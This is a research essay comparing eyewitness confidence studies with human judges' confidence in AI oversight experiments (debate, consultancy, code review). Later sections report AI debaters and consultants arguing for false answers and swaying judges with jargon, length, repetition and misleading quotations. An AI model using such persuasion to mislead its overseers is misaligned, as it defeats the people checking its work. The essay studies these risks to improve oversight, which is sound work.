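Courts often tell jurors to trust a witness less if the light was poor, the offender had a weapon or a long time passed before the lineup. Wixted and Wells suspected that such conditions matter less when the witness is confident. Several experiments found that poor conditions made confident identifications rarer but hardly less accurate. In one, some participants had only five seconds to look at a research assistant, and another had delays of up to nine months.

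Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) used the Houston data to argue the opposite. They classed a witness's view as poor if at least two of seven conditions, such as lighting and length of exposure, were unfavourable. When "positive" witnesses had a good view, 87% of their picks were suspects and the rest were fillers. When they had a poor view, only 71% of their picks were suspects.

Wixted and Mickes reply that a court instead wants to know how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty. In an experiment by Ayala and colleagues, participants saw the offender from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. At the two shortest distances, 88% of confident picks landed on the suspect, and at 110 and 160 feet 73% did, which is very close to the Houston figures. But the suspects identified in those picks were guilty 98% and 96% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

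That is a good answer for a jury, but the fall from 87% to 71% is, by inference, more relevant to a judge choosing among several AI answers.

High-confidence accuracy did fall in very poor conditions. At 210 feet it was 89%, and fewer than 3% of participants made a confident suspect identification, compared with 33% at 10 feet. In a similar experiment, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) found a much steeper fall, from about 97% at 3 metres to 63% at 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes give that result little weight because they estimate that only 19 of the 1,194 participants at 20 metres confidently identified a suspect, so a few careless people could have distorted the 63% figure.

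However, their estimate counts only one in six of the confident picks from lineups without the offender, because only one of the six faces would have been the suspect. This implies that roughly 40 people at that distance confidently picked someone from a lineup of innocent faces, which is hard to explain by a few careless participants. Although most people with a very poor view know that they can't identify anyone, some evidently believe they can.

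### Fast decisions

*Decision time and confidence predict choosers' identification performance in photographic showups* explains that, under signal detection theory, a strong memory should produce a fast, confident and accurate decision. The largest test so far is in a University of Bristol doctoral thesis, *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), which pooled raw data on more than 58,000 identifications from published papers. Identifications that were both confident and fast were consistently more than 90% accurate across a wide range of conditions. The thesis does not come from a neutral party in the dispute, because Mickes was one of its supervisors.

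The thesis also tested whether observers can use these signs to judge a witness's accuracy. Observers watched videos of witnesses making identifications and relied on how confident and quick the witnesses seemed, but they did no better than chance at telling right identifications from wrong ones. It is therefore worth recording a witness's own confidence rating rather than relying on an observer's impression.

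An eyewitness's confidence seems to be a better guide to accuracy than the speed of the identification. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, ran four experiments that varied how well people could remember the offender's face and whether they saw a lineup or a showup (a single suspect). Correct identifications were faster than false ones throughout, especially in lineups, but confidence tracked accuracy more closely. Both were weaker guides when people said that the offender wasn't there. If the same pattern holds for people judging AI outputs, a judge who confidently rejects an output may deserve less trust than one who confidently accepts it, and a developer would have to measure the reliability of confidence separately for rejections and acceptances.

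A showup is the test most like reviewing a single AI output. In the first study in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026), all 72 people who said the person was "definitely" the one they had seen were right, as were 28 of the 35 who said "probably". These participants remembered the face well, though, recognising the guilty suspect 86% of the time and wrongly identifying an innocent one only 6% of the time. For highly suggestive showups, Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of high-confidence identifications at about 80%.

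### First identifications in wrongful convictions

If witnesses often make confident mistakes at the first test, some of those mistakes should appear in the records of wrongful convictions. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people cleared by DNA in the United States. Mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 190 of the convictions, and he obtained trial records for 161 of them. In 91 of those, the records contained an early warning, because the witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, had said they never saw the offender's face, or admitted at trial that they had been unsure.

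Wixted and others cited these cases as evidence that mistaken witnesses had been unsure at first. Garrett himself objected in *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020), written with Loftus and two other researchers. The paper points out that the records don't show how sure the witnesses were in the other 70 cases. Even in the 91, the information comes from what witnesses recalled at trial, often long afterwards. Only four of the 161 identification procedures had been recorded in full.

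Wixted published a larger analysis in 2025. According to Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, his team examined more than 900 exonerations and found reports of the first identification for 208. In 18 of these, the witness had confidently identified the innocent suspect. The other 190 witnesses had rejected the lineup, picked a filler or hesitated.

Some witnesses are confident when they first identify the wrong person, but these cases made up only about 9% of the mistakes with a known history. That figure doesn't measure how often confident witnesses are wrong, because the sample contains no correct identifications. Confident mistakes may also be under-represented, because a conviction that began with a hesitant witness is probably easier to overturn. Wixted has counted five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped.

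Berkowitz and colleagues also think some researchers have encouraged courts to rely too heavily on confidence. They quote Wixted's testimony in a 2019 New York trial that initial confidence was the most important factor. They note that confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy for children under 11, adults of 40 or over and people who are bad at recognising faces. A witness may also have seen the suspect elsewhere before the first official test. They imagine a shop clerk who sees a man's mugshot in a newspaper, decides that he was the attacker, and then confidently picks him from a lineup. That identification would be worthless even if the police followed all five rules.

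Wixted and Mickes agree that confidence is unlikely to be reliable if something has contaminated the witness's memory before the first test, and they reject the slogan "confidence trumps all". They want investigators to consider each case individually, including how quickly the witness decided and what words they used.

Even an accurate estimate of how often confident lineup identifications are right may not hold in court. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 2% are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, only 294 guilty suspects go to trial, and about 40% of defendants at trial are innocent. Under other plausible assumptions, the share is only 4%. By inference, something similar could happen in AI oversight if software automatically approved most of the good outputs and sent the rest to human judges. The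 judges' confident approvals would then be wrong more often than in tests on a full range of outputs.

### Lineups that meet only some of the conditions

Loftus and Greenspan used a late-2011 survey of 619 American police agencies to find out how common pristine lineups were. About 84% of the agencies warned witnesses that the offender might be absent, and 69% allowed only one suspect in each lineup. Agencies documented a witness's confidence for 76% of identifications. But photo lineups were double-blind only about 31% of the time, so fewer than a third of them could have met all five conditions. Loftus and Greenspan ask what a court should make of a lineup that meets two or three of the conditions.

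Wixted and Wells had already said that their claim did not apply without qualification to places that had not reformed their procedures. They also admitted that nobody had studied in detail how much each departure from the rules, other than unfair lineups, reduces the accuracy of high-confidence identifications.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, think that confidence is useful even when police break some of the rules. They argue that the evidence shows confidence is informative under pristine conditions, but not that it is informative only under those conditions. With unfair lineups, accuracy still rose steeply with confidence, though its maximum was lower. In another experiment they describe, an officer steered witnesses towards the suspect. Witnesses who picked a guilty suspect were as confident as usual, but those who picked an innocent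 one were less confident, which was a useful warning.

In another experiment, suspect identifications were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses had heard that the offender might be absent. The researchers did not ask these witnesses how confident they were, so the result is only indirect evidence about confident witnesses. Mickes and colleagues also note that the list of rules keeps changing. Six years earlier, many researchers would have included a rule to show the photographs one at a time, but the US Department of Justice now suspects that this may reduce accuracy. Mickes and colleagues worry that jurors told to disregard confidence whenever police broke a rule would lose some of their best evidence.

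Confidence stated at the first identification is probably more informative than confidence stated at trial. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found a partial exception, in which confidence was strongly related to accuracy in a second lineup as well as the first. Both lineups used the same fillers, so the suspect was not the only familiar face the second time.

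The two groups disagree less about the data than about what people should do with it. In the direct comparisons, between a fifth and a third of confident identifications from unfair lineups were wrong, which is far too many for anyone to act on confidence alone. But confident witnesses were still more likely to be right than hesitant ones. This suggests that a developer with an imperfect oversight protocol could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck first, but could not safely skip checking the confident ones.

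### What researchers now agree on

Several researchers from different sides of these arguments have since signed a joint statement, *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025). They include Ryan Fitzgerald, who had questioned the fairness of the Houston lineups, and Kimberley Wade, who worked on the black-eye experiment. They agree that the relationship between confidence and accuracy varies predictably with how the police selected the suspect, how they designed the test, when and how they ran it, and when they asked for the witness's confidence. The signatories describe this as an emerging consensus and do not treat every claim in it as firmly established.

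How police choose the suspect is also important, and none of the five rules fully covers it. Police who find a suspect because he resembles a sketch or a security-camera image may put an innocent man who looks like the offender into an otherwise well-run lineup. Fillers chosen only to fit the witness's verbal description won't protect him.

Lindsay and colleagues also agree that in some conditions a witness's response is strong evidence of innocence. A witness who picks a filler in effect judges that person to look more like the offender than the suspect does. Wixted and Wells cite an analysis of laboratory studies which found that when one witness picks the suspect and two others pick a filler or nobody, the combined evidence usually points towards innocence. Yet in a 2012 survey, 37% of American agencies said they wrote no report of a lineup if the witness had not identified the suspect.

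In a recent survey of memory experts, 90% agreed that confidence can be informative if police follow best practice and ask for it immediately. Experts were much more sceptical in 2001. This is a much weaker claim than that confident witnesses are right 97% of the time, and Loftus told Science Focus that Wixted still overstates how accurate memory is. They still disagree about how often real witnesses reach the first test with uncontaminated memories, which laboratory experiments cannot settle. Police practice lags behind even what most experts accept. The United Kingdom, for example, has no official recommendation that police record a witness's confidence.

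## Whether a judge of AI outputs is more like a witness or a juror

A confident witness at a fair first lineup is usually right, but people who assess witnesses, as jurors do, are much less reliable. Which finding applies to a judge of AI outputs depends on whether the judge is more like a witness or a juror.

### Two roles in one protocol

On one reading, the judge is like a witness who has looked at the evidence, and the developer is like a detective who relies on the witness's report.

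On the other reading, the AI is the witness. It makes claims about medicine, law or a piece of software, and the judge, like a juror, must decide whether to believe them without having seen the facts. AISI notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness even if they know little about the subject, and asks whether AI models show similar signals.

In most protocols, the judge acts as both a juror and a witness. The judge first weighs the AI's claims, as a juror would, and then gives the developer a verdict and their confidence in it, as a witness would. If the judge misreads how reliable the AI is, that mistake carries over into the confidence they report.

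The more a judge can check for themselves, the more they are like a witness. A nurse who rates an answer about a drug dose can compare it with what she knows, much as a witness compares a face with a memory. A rater with no medical knowledge has to rely on what the AI says.

A debate looks more like a trial, but its judge still observes some things directly. In Irving and Askell's debate about a holiday, the judge has to take it on trust that an expedited passport takes two weeks, but can see from the exchange whether the side arguing for Bali answered the objection about passports.

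Someone reviewing code they can't run can still read the whole program and, in principle, trace what it does line by line. But AISI expects that auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they review, so many would rely on the AI's comments and its account of the tests. The protocol's designer can instead have reviewers run the tests themselves, which makes them witnesses to the results, at least for the cases the tests cover.

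### How well people assess witnesses

Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, studied people in both roles. In an earlier experiment, witnesses watched a video of a laptop theft, filmed themselves picking someone from a six-person lineup, and answered questions about their confidence, their view of the thief, the difficulty of the choice and their memory for strangers' faces. Helm and Chen showed 487 American adults four of these recordings each, two of correct identifications and two of false ones. These assessors, who did not know the mix, judged whether each identification was correct and rated their confidence in that judgment.

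They accepted 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones, so about a third of the identifications they accepted were false. They did better than chance, with 26% of them judging all four recordings correctly, compared with the roughly 6% expected from guessing.

The assessors' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only when the witness's identification was correct. For these identifications, each extra ten points of confidence raised the odds that the assessor was right by about 65%. For false identifications, assessors who believed the witness were about as confident as those who did not. One possible reason is that people feel surer when they accept something than when they reject it, which would strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy for correct identifications and weaken it for false ones. If judges of AI outputs behave the same way, their confidence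 will be least informative on the outputs a developer most needs them to catch.

In the Bristol thesis *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them*, evaluators judged witnesses' accuracy no better than chance. They relied on how confident and quick the witnesses seemed, and they misjudged how hard the witnesses were working to remember. But in an experiment in the same thesis with more than 500 participants, signs of this effort helped predict accuracy.

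Helm and Chen's assessors may have done better because they heard the witnesses answer direct questions. Those who got three or four judgments right wrote more often about what the witnesses said about their view, their attention and the difficulty of the choice. The others wrote more about how detailed the witness's description was or whether the witness seemed hesitant. Helm and Chen compared the wording afterwards, so this doesn't prove that listening to the answers caused the better judgments. Accuracy also varied between the earlier studies they review, from 42% to 73%.

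Some of Helm and Chen's assessors read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read percentages adapted from Wixted and Wells, including that high-confidence identifications are correct about 95% of the time. Neither text significantly improved accuracy or changed how assessors used the witness's confidence. The percentages may also have been a poor fit for the task, because they leave out cases where the witness picked a filler.

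People sometimes believe a witness less when the witness gives a reason. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, showed 300 people a series of lineups, each with the witness's choice marked and a short statement of confidence. The participants rated how likely the suspect was to be guilty, on a scale from 50% to 100%. The average rating was 79% when a highly confident witness gave no reason, 82% when the witness added something like "I would never forget him", and 69% when the witness cited a visible feature, such as the suspect's nose.

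Observers still discounted witnesses who cited a facial feature when the witnesses gave their confidence as a number, so vague wording was not the cause. The discount was largest when observers could see the whole lineup and smallest when they saw no face. Dodson and Dobolyi think observers who hear a witness mention the suspect's nose look at it, find it ordinary and mark the witness down, whereas they cannot check a statement like "I would never forget him". *The Role of Feature and Familiarity Justifications* reports the same effect with cars, weapons and unfamiliar objects.

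This discount is probably a mistake, since Dodson and Dobolyi cite evidence that people recognise faces more accurately when they remember a specific feature. The discount could also affect many cases, because about 30% of the witnesses in a study of 183 real cases mentioned a specific feature.

Researchers at the University of Virginia tested whether AI could correct the bias. According to Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, 1,010 people rated identifications, most of them with an AI's prediction of how likely the witness was to be right. The prediction removed the bias in people who found the AI very useful, but not in those who distrusted it. All the identifications were correct, so the experiment could not show whether the AI helped people tell correct identifications from mistaken ones.

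A second experiment did test that. Kelso (2024) reports in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* that people could distinguish correct from incorrect identifications on their own, and did so better with AI assistance. The assistance helped when witnesses cited a feature or said they recognised the person, but not when they said only that he looked familiar. The research team published its results as *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications* (2025).

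Software can also assess witnesses by itself. *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses* found that witnesses' words contain information about accuracy that their numerical ratings and response times do not. Grabman (2022), in *Understanding Verbal Confidence Statements*, found that programs trained on such statements did about as well as human evaluators or better. But the programs overestimated accuracy when witnesses had received feedback after choosing, because the feedback had affected their statements. This suggests that a developer could ask judges to explain their confidence in a sentence as well as rate it numerically, but should collect both before giving the judges feedback.

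### How people read an AI's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an AI's answers from their wording. Participants read a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they computed from its output probabilities and which users do not normally see.

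The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between .75 and .78. The participants scored only about .59 or .60, where guessing would score .50. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. These models are now old, so the gap may have changed.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and whether the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants' trust in the answers closely followed this wording. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

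Giving reasons made the AI more believable, whereas witnesses became less believable when they cited a feature. Dodson and Dobolyi's account may explain both results. Most participants did not know enough to check the AI's explanations, so these may have worked like a witness's statement "I would never forget him", which an observer has to accept without checking.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. On these, participants were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers did not improve, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. The improvement could still be valuable for oversight, because a judge could pass doubtful answers on to an expert.

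An AI's ordinary wording is a poor substitute for this kind of matching. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to express certainty or doubt in their answers to exam questions. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. People tended to rely on such answers, and they relied even more on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt. This is a problem because models seldom express doubt unless asked.

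Asking a model for its confidence does not fully solve the problem either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to give its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

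In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, numerical confidence ratings predicted correctness with AUCs of .51 to .68. Probabilities taken from the models' internal calculations did better, at .62 to .80. Stated confidence was tied to commitment in four reasoning models too. A model's "90%" may therefore reflect its readiness to stand by an answer more than the evidence for that answer. Users of many deployed models can see only the stated figure, not the internal probabilities.

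How informative a model's stated confidence is depends on the model and the task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions using the Brier score, which penalises the gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several others did worse than a calibrated random baseline, and newer models were not always better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a much narrower test of six frontier models, found that the stated confidence of five was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The models differed consistently in their average confidence, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

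Task difficulty is another reason not to treat an AI like a human witness. Lebensfeld (2022) notes that evaluators tend to distrust confident witnesses who had a poor view, although these witnesses are often nearly as accurate as confident witnesses who had a good view. Distrusting a confident AI on a hard task, however, seems justified. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

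Expressing probabilities in words adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative probability phrases. A reader may therefore take a model's "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model associates with the word. Numbers avoid this ambiguity, even if they are badly calibrated.

### Whether the witness findings carry over

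The argument for applying the witness research to judges has three premises. The same thing must cause both a judge's confidence and their accuracy, the judge must have direct access to it, and the procedure must not disturb the link between confidence and accuracy. If all three hold, a more confident judge should be more likely to be right, although the exact percentages from lineup studies still wouldn't apply.

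When a witness views a lineup, how strongly a face matches memory affects both confidence and accuracy. Memory for events seems to work similarly. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2022) interviewed people about a staged crime immediately and again two weeks later. In both interviews, delays and hedges predicted which memories were wrong, and these signs of effort partly explained why confidence tracked accuracy.

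The first premise can fail even for memory. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* describes experiments in which people choose between a picture they have seen and a similar new one. Researchers have repeatedly found that some kinds of similarity make people more confident but less accurate.

For an argument, the shared cause of confidence and accuracy would be the argument's quality. A judge who follows a sound proof step by step is convinced because the proof is sound. But length and a confident tone also convince people, and neither makes an answer true. Some link between confidence and accuracy remains, since users in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were more confident when the model was right. The low AUCs in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest the link is weak for people who don't know the subject.

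Direct access is also more limited for arguments. A witness can often feel that a memory is faint, and Gronlund and Benjamin point out that people with a weak memory can answer vaguely or say that they don't know. A judge can likewise tell how convincing an argument seems, but may not notice that the AI left out a fact or that nobody raised a particular objection.

The third premise holds for a properly run police lineup, since nothing in it is meant to persuade the witness. Even then, later events can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Gustafsson and colleagues found that repeating an account made people more confident in wrong memories. An AI's explanation can weaken the link from the start, because it influences the judge who has to assess it. Training may make this worse by leaving the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, as *Automated alignment is harder than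 you think* warns.

The table applies the premises to a lineup and to the three oversight tasks. The entries for oversight are inferences, not measurements.

| Task | Do confidence and accuracy share a cause? | Does the judge have direct access to it? | Does the procedure leave the link alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a face at a fair first lineup | Usually, the strength of the match | Yes, through memory | Yes, if police follow the rules |
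| Rating a single answer | Yes, as far as the rater knows the subject | Only to what the rater already knows | Not if the explanation persuades without informing |
| Judging a debate | Yes, if the honest side exposes flaws the judge can follow | To the exchange, but not to the facts behind it | Only if each side corrects the other's misleading claims |
| Reviewing code without running it | Yes, if the reviewer can trace what it does | To the code, but not to its behaviour | Not if the AI's comments or summaries mislead |

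The witness research should therefore apply best to the parts of a task that judges can check for themselves. A developer could ask judges to mark which points they verified and which they took on the AI's word, and to rate their confidence in each separately. An experimenter could then use questions with known answers to test whether confidence tracks accuracy more closely for the verified points.

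## How well judges' confidence tracked accuracy in AI oversight experiments

In several experiments, human judges gave both a verdict and a confidence rating on questions with known answers, and the results conflict. In one debate experiment, keeping only the more confident verdicts raised accuracy to 94%. In another, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

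In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, but the judge could not. The judge saw a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could pick misleading passages but not invent them. The experimenters counted an answer as correct if every careful reader of the story had chosen it. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, served as both debaters and judges.

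After each round the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right, then either stopped or paid a small penalty for another round. The final score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who says 99% scores almost 0 if right and about −6.6 if wrong. This gave judges a reason to correct any overconfidence, and they had the opportunity to do so because they learned the right answer after every session.

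Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, too close to show a difference.

In the human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only four points better than human-debate verdicts as a whole. Faulty questions explain part of this overconfidence. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the answer key that nobody could expect to score above about 92.5%. But the judges knew how the questions had been written, and a well-calibrated judge would have allowed for faulty ones by seldom reporting confidence as high as 95%.

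Michael and colleagues also sorted final verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, debate judges tended to be right more often than they expected, and consultancy judges less often. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four conditions.

Confident mistakes can greatly lower a judge's score. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by saying 50% and stopping there. The penalty for using about four rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of a point. A judge who said 74% every time would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty, well above the consultancy judges' average even with their penalty removed. A developer who took the consultancy judges'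 probabilities at face value would therefore have gained nothing over a coin toss, even though 74% of their verdicts were right.

Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates with mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded them. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and judges cannot easily lower their confidence to allow for evidence they do not know exists.

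*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but with only AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and a second model picked the most persuasive draft. A tool again checked quotations against the story. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, on a scale from 5% to 95%, and received no feedback.

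Human judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

Confidence was much more useful here. In debates that the judge only read, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate. We can work out roughly how accurate the discarded ones were:

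(.88 − .65 × .94) ÷ .35 ≈ .77

The judges' confidence helped to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer could have used it to choose about a third of the questions for rechecking and caught about two-thirds of the mistakes. The judges were too cautious, though, since verdicts with less than 75% confidence were right about 77% of the time.

GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, was overconfident when judging the same transcripts. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was more than 98% sure both times. Evidence about human judges' confidence therefore can't be applied to AI judges without a separate test.

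The experiments differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why one group of judges was overconfident at the top of the scale and the other underconfident. Khan and colleagues screened their judges, gave them weeks of practice, and capped the confidence they could state at 95%. Their debaters were also AI systems from 2023 and 2024, which were probably worse at defending a false answer than university debaters.

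### Non-programmers judging code

In both reading experiments, debaters knew more than judges only because they had read a story. Advanced AI systems may also reason in ways their judges cannot follow. To create a gap in skill, researchers at New York University showed a short function and an input to people who could not program, and asked them which of two outputs the function would produce. AI systems served as the debaters and consultants, and running the code showed which answer was right.

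The judges stated probabilities, but the experiment ended after two pilots. Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, which is far too few to calculate accuracy at different levels of confidence.

The researchers stopped because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could catch them without understanding the code. One consultant asserted that 14 is less than 5. Another defended its answer as a metaphorical reading of the function. On harder questions, the AI systems arguing for the right answer also made mistakes. Since the dishonest consultants rarely fooled anyone, the setting could not test whether debate protects a judge from a skilled liar, and the researchers did not count the result as evidence against debate. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the design might work better now.

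The judges' explanations still show that they reached their verdicts in different ways. One judge worked through the function by hand and was fairly sure of the result, much like a witness. Another, in a juror's position, was unsure but believed the consultant because it gave the same evidence whatever it was asked. Such consistency is weak evidence of truth when an AI has been told which answer to defend.

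### Claims people already have opinions about

Judges in the reading experiments had no prior opinion on the questions. In 91% of the debates and consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, they began between 45% and 55% sure. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against journal articles.

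Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and the other half believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of discussion with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The AI systems could cite sources, but the judges could not open them. The table gives accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

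| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's accuracy lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the smaller lead was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The leads differ because consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and seemed to raise it among sceptical ones. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because a direct test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior belief was not significant (p = .13).

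Confidence also matched accuracy better after debates. The Brier score, an average squared error, improved from .272 to .231 in debates and worsened from .266 to .335 in consultancies. Judges would have scored better after consultancies by always saying 50%, which scores .25. Even the debate score was unimpressive, since a judge who was right 70% of the time and always said 70% would score .21.

Judges were overconfident after both protocols, most of all when their confidence was above 80%. Rahman and colleagues plot accuracy against final confidence but do not state the accuracy at each confidence level.

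Judges who were less than 40% confident before a debate were right 76.7% of the time after it, compared with 66.7% of those between 40% and 70% and 70.7% of those above 70%. Based on how often judges changed their answers, we estimate that before the debate, those above 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time and the others about 56%. Initial confidence was therefore some guide to whether a judge's first answer was right, but not to whether the final answer was, because debate mostly helped the judges who had been unsure.

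An eyewitness's initial confidence rating is usually the most reliable one. By inference, the closest equivalent in a debate is the confidence a judge states immediately after the last argument and before any feedback. A rating given before the debate is not equivalent, because it measures what the judge already knew.

Consultancy also made some mistaken judges more confident. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer gained 20 points of confidence on average after a consultancy and 10 after a debate.

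Some of debate's lead over consultancy could come from the judges' practice and how they were selected. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges probably knew no more about COVID-19 than the full group, since judges' accuracy was similar at the start of the debates and the consultancies. But they had practised and may have been better at weighing arguments.

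The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects and again improved judges' calibration.

### Confident and wrong about who did it

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that judges' confidence barely predicted whether their verdicts were correct. The experiment used four short detective mysteries with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often thought guilty. Both debaters worked from the same story and were told not to invent facts. Each of the 369 judges read six turns of one debate, but not the story, and rated their confidence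 in their verdict from 1 to 7. They received a 50-cent bonus if the verdict was correct.

In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical device that added no real evidence. That side kept returning to the facts in its opening statement, reasoned fallaciously, used technical-sounding jargon or argued at greater length. The other four debates had no such device. The devices helped the truthful side as often as the other side.

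Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a device, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Using a device therefore shifted judges towards the speaker who used one by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half the 17.2-point difference (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four devices seemed to have similar effects, between 7 and 11 points, but with about 75 judges per device, none of the effects was significant alone.

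Accuracy did not rise with confidence. The 107 judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. With so few judges, the margin of error is nearly ten points either way, so they may have done no worse than guessing, but their true accuracy is very unlikely to be as high as two-thirds.

More confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater. Each extra point of confidence raised the odds by an estimated 19%, but this was one of many exploratory tests and only just reached significance (p = .048).

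Part of the explanation may be that the evidence barely separated the two answers, so these judges could hardly tell which was right and their confidence had little to track. Their overall accuracy was about 52% in the published counts, and it was almost the same in plain and manipulated debates.

The average also hides large differences between stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right in the easiest story and 29% in the hardest. In the hardest story, the debate led most of these judges to the wrong suspect, and those who found the misleading evidence strongest may have been the most confident. More confident judges could then be more accurate in the easy stories but less accurate in the hard ones, so pooling all four would show no relationship between confidence and accuracy. Analyzing confidence within each story could test this inference.

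Liu and colleagues selected their manipulated debates for their effect on AI judges. They gave each one to six AI judges, kept it only if the device moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and regenerated the debates that failed. An average long-winded or jargon-filled argument may therefore sway people less than the 8.6-point shift suggests. The experiment also cannot show how often AI debaters would use such devices without instructions. But training a debater to win would also favour whatever works on its judges, so the selected manipulations may be a realistic test of the danger from such a debater.

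The screening also affects the result on confidence, because 86 of the 107 highly confident judges had read a manipulated debate. The remaining 21 are too few to show whether confidence is more informative in plain debates.

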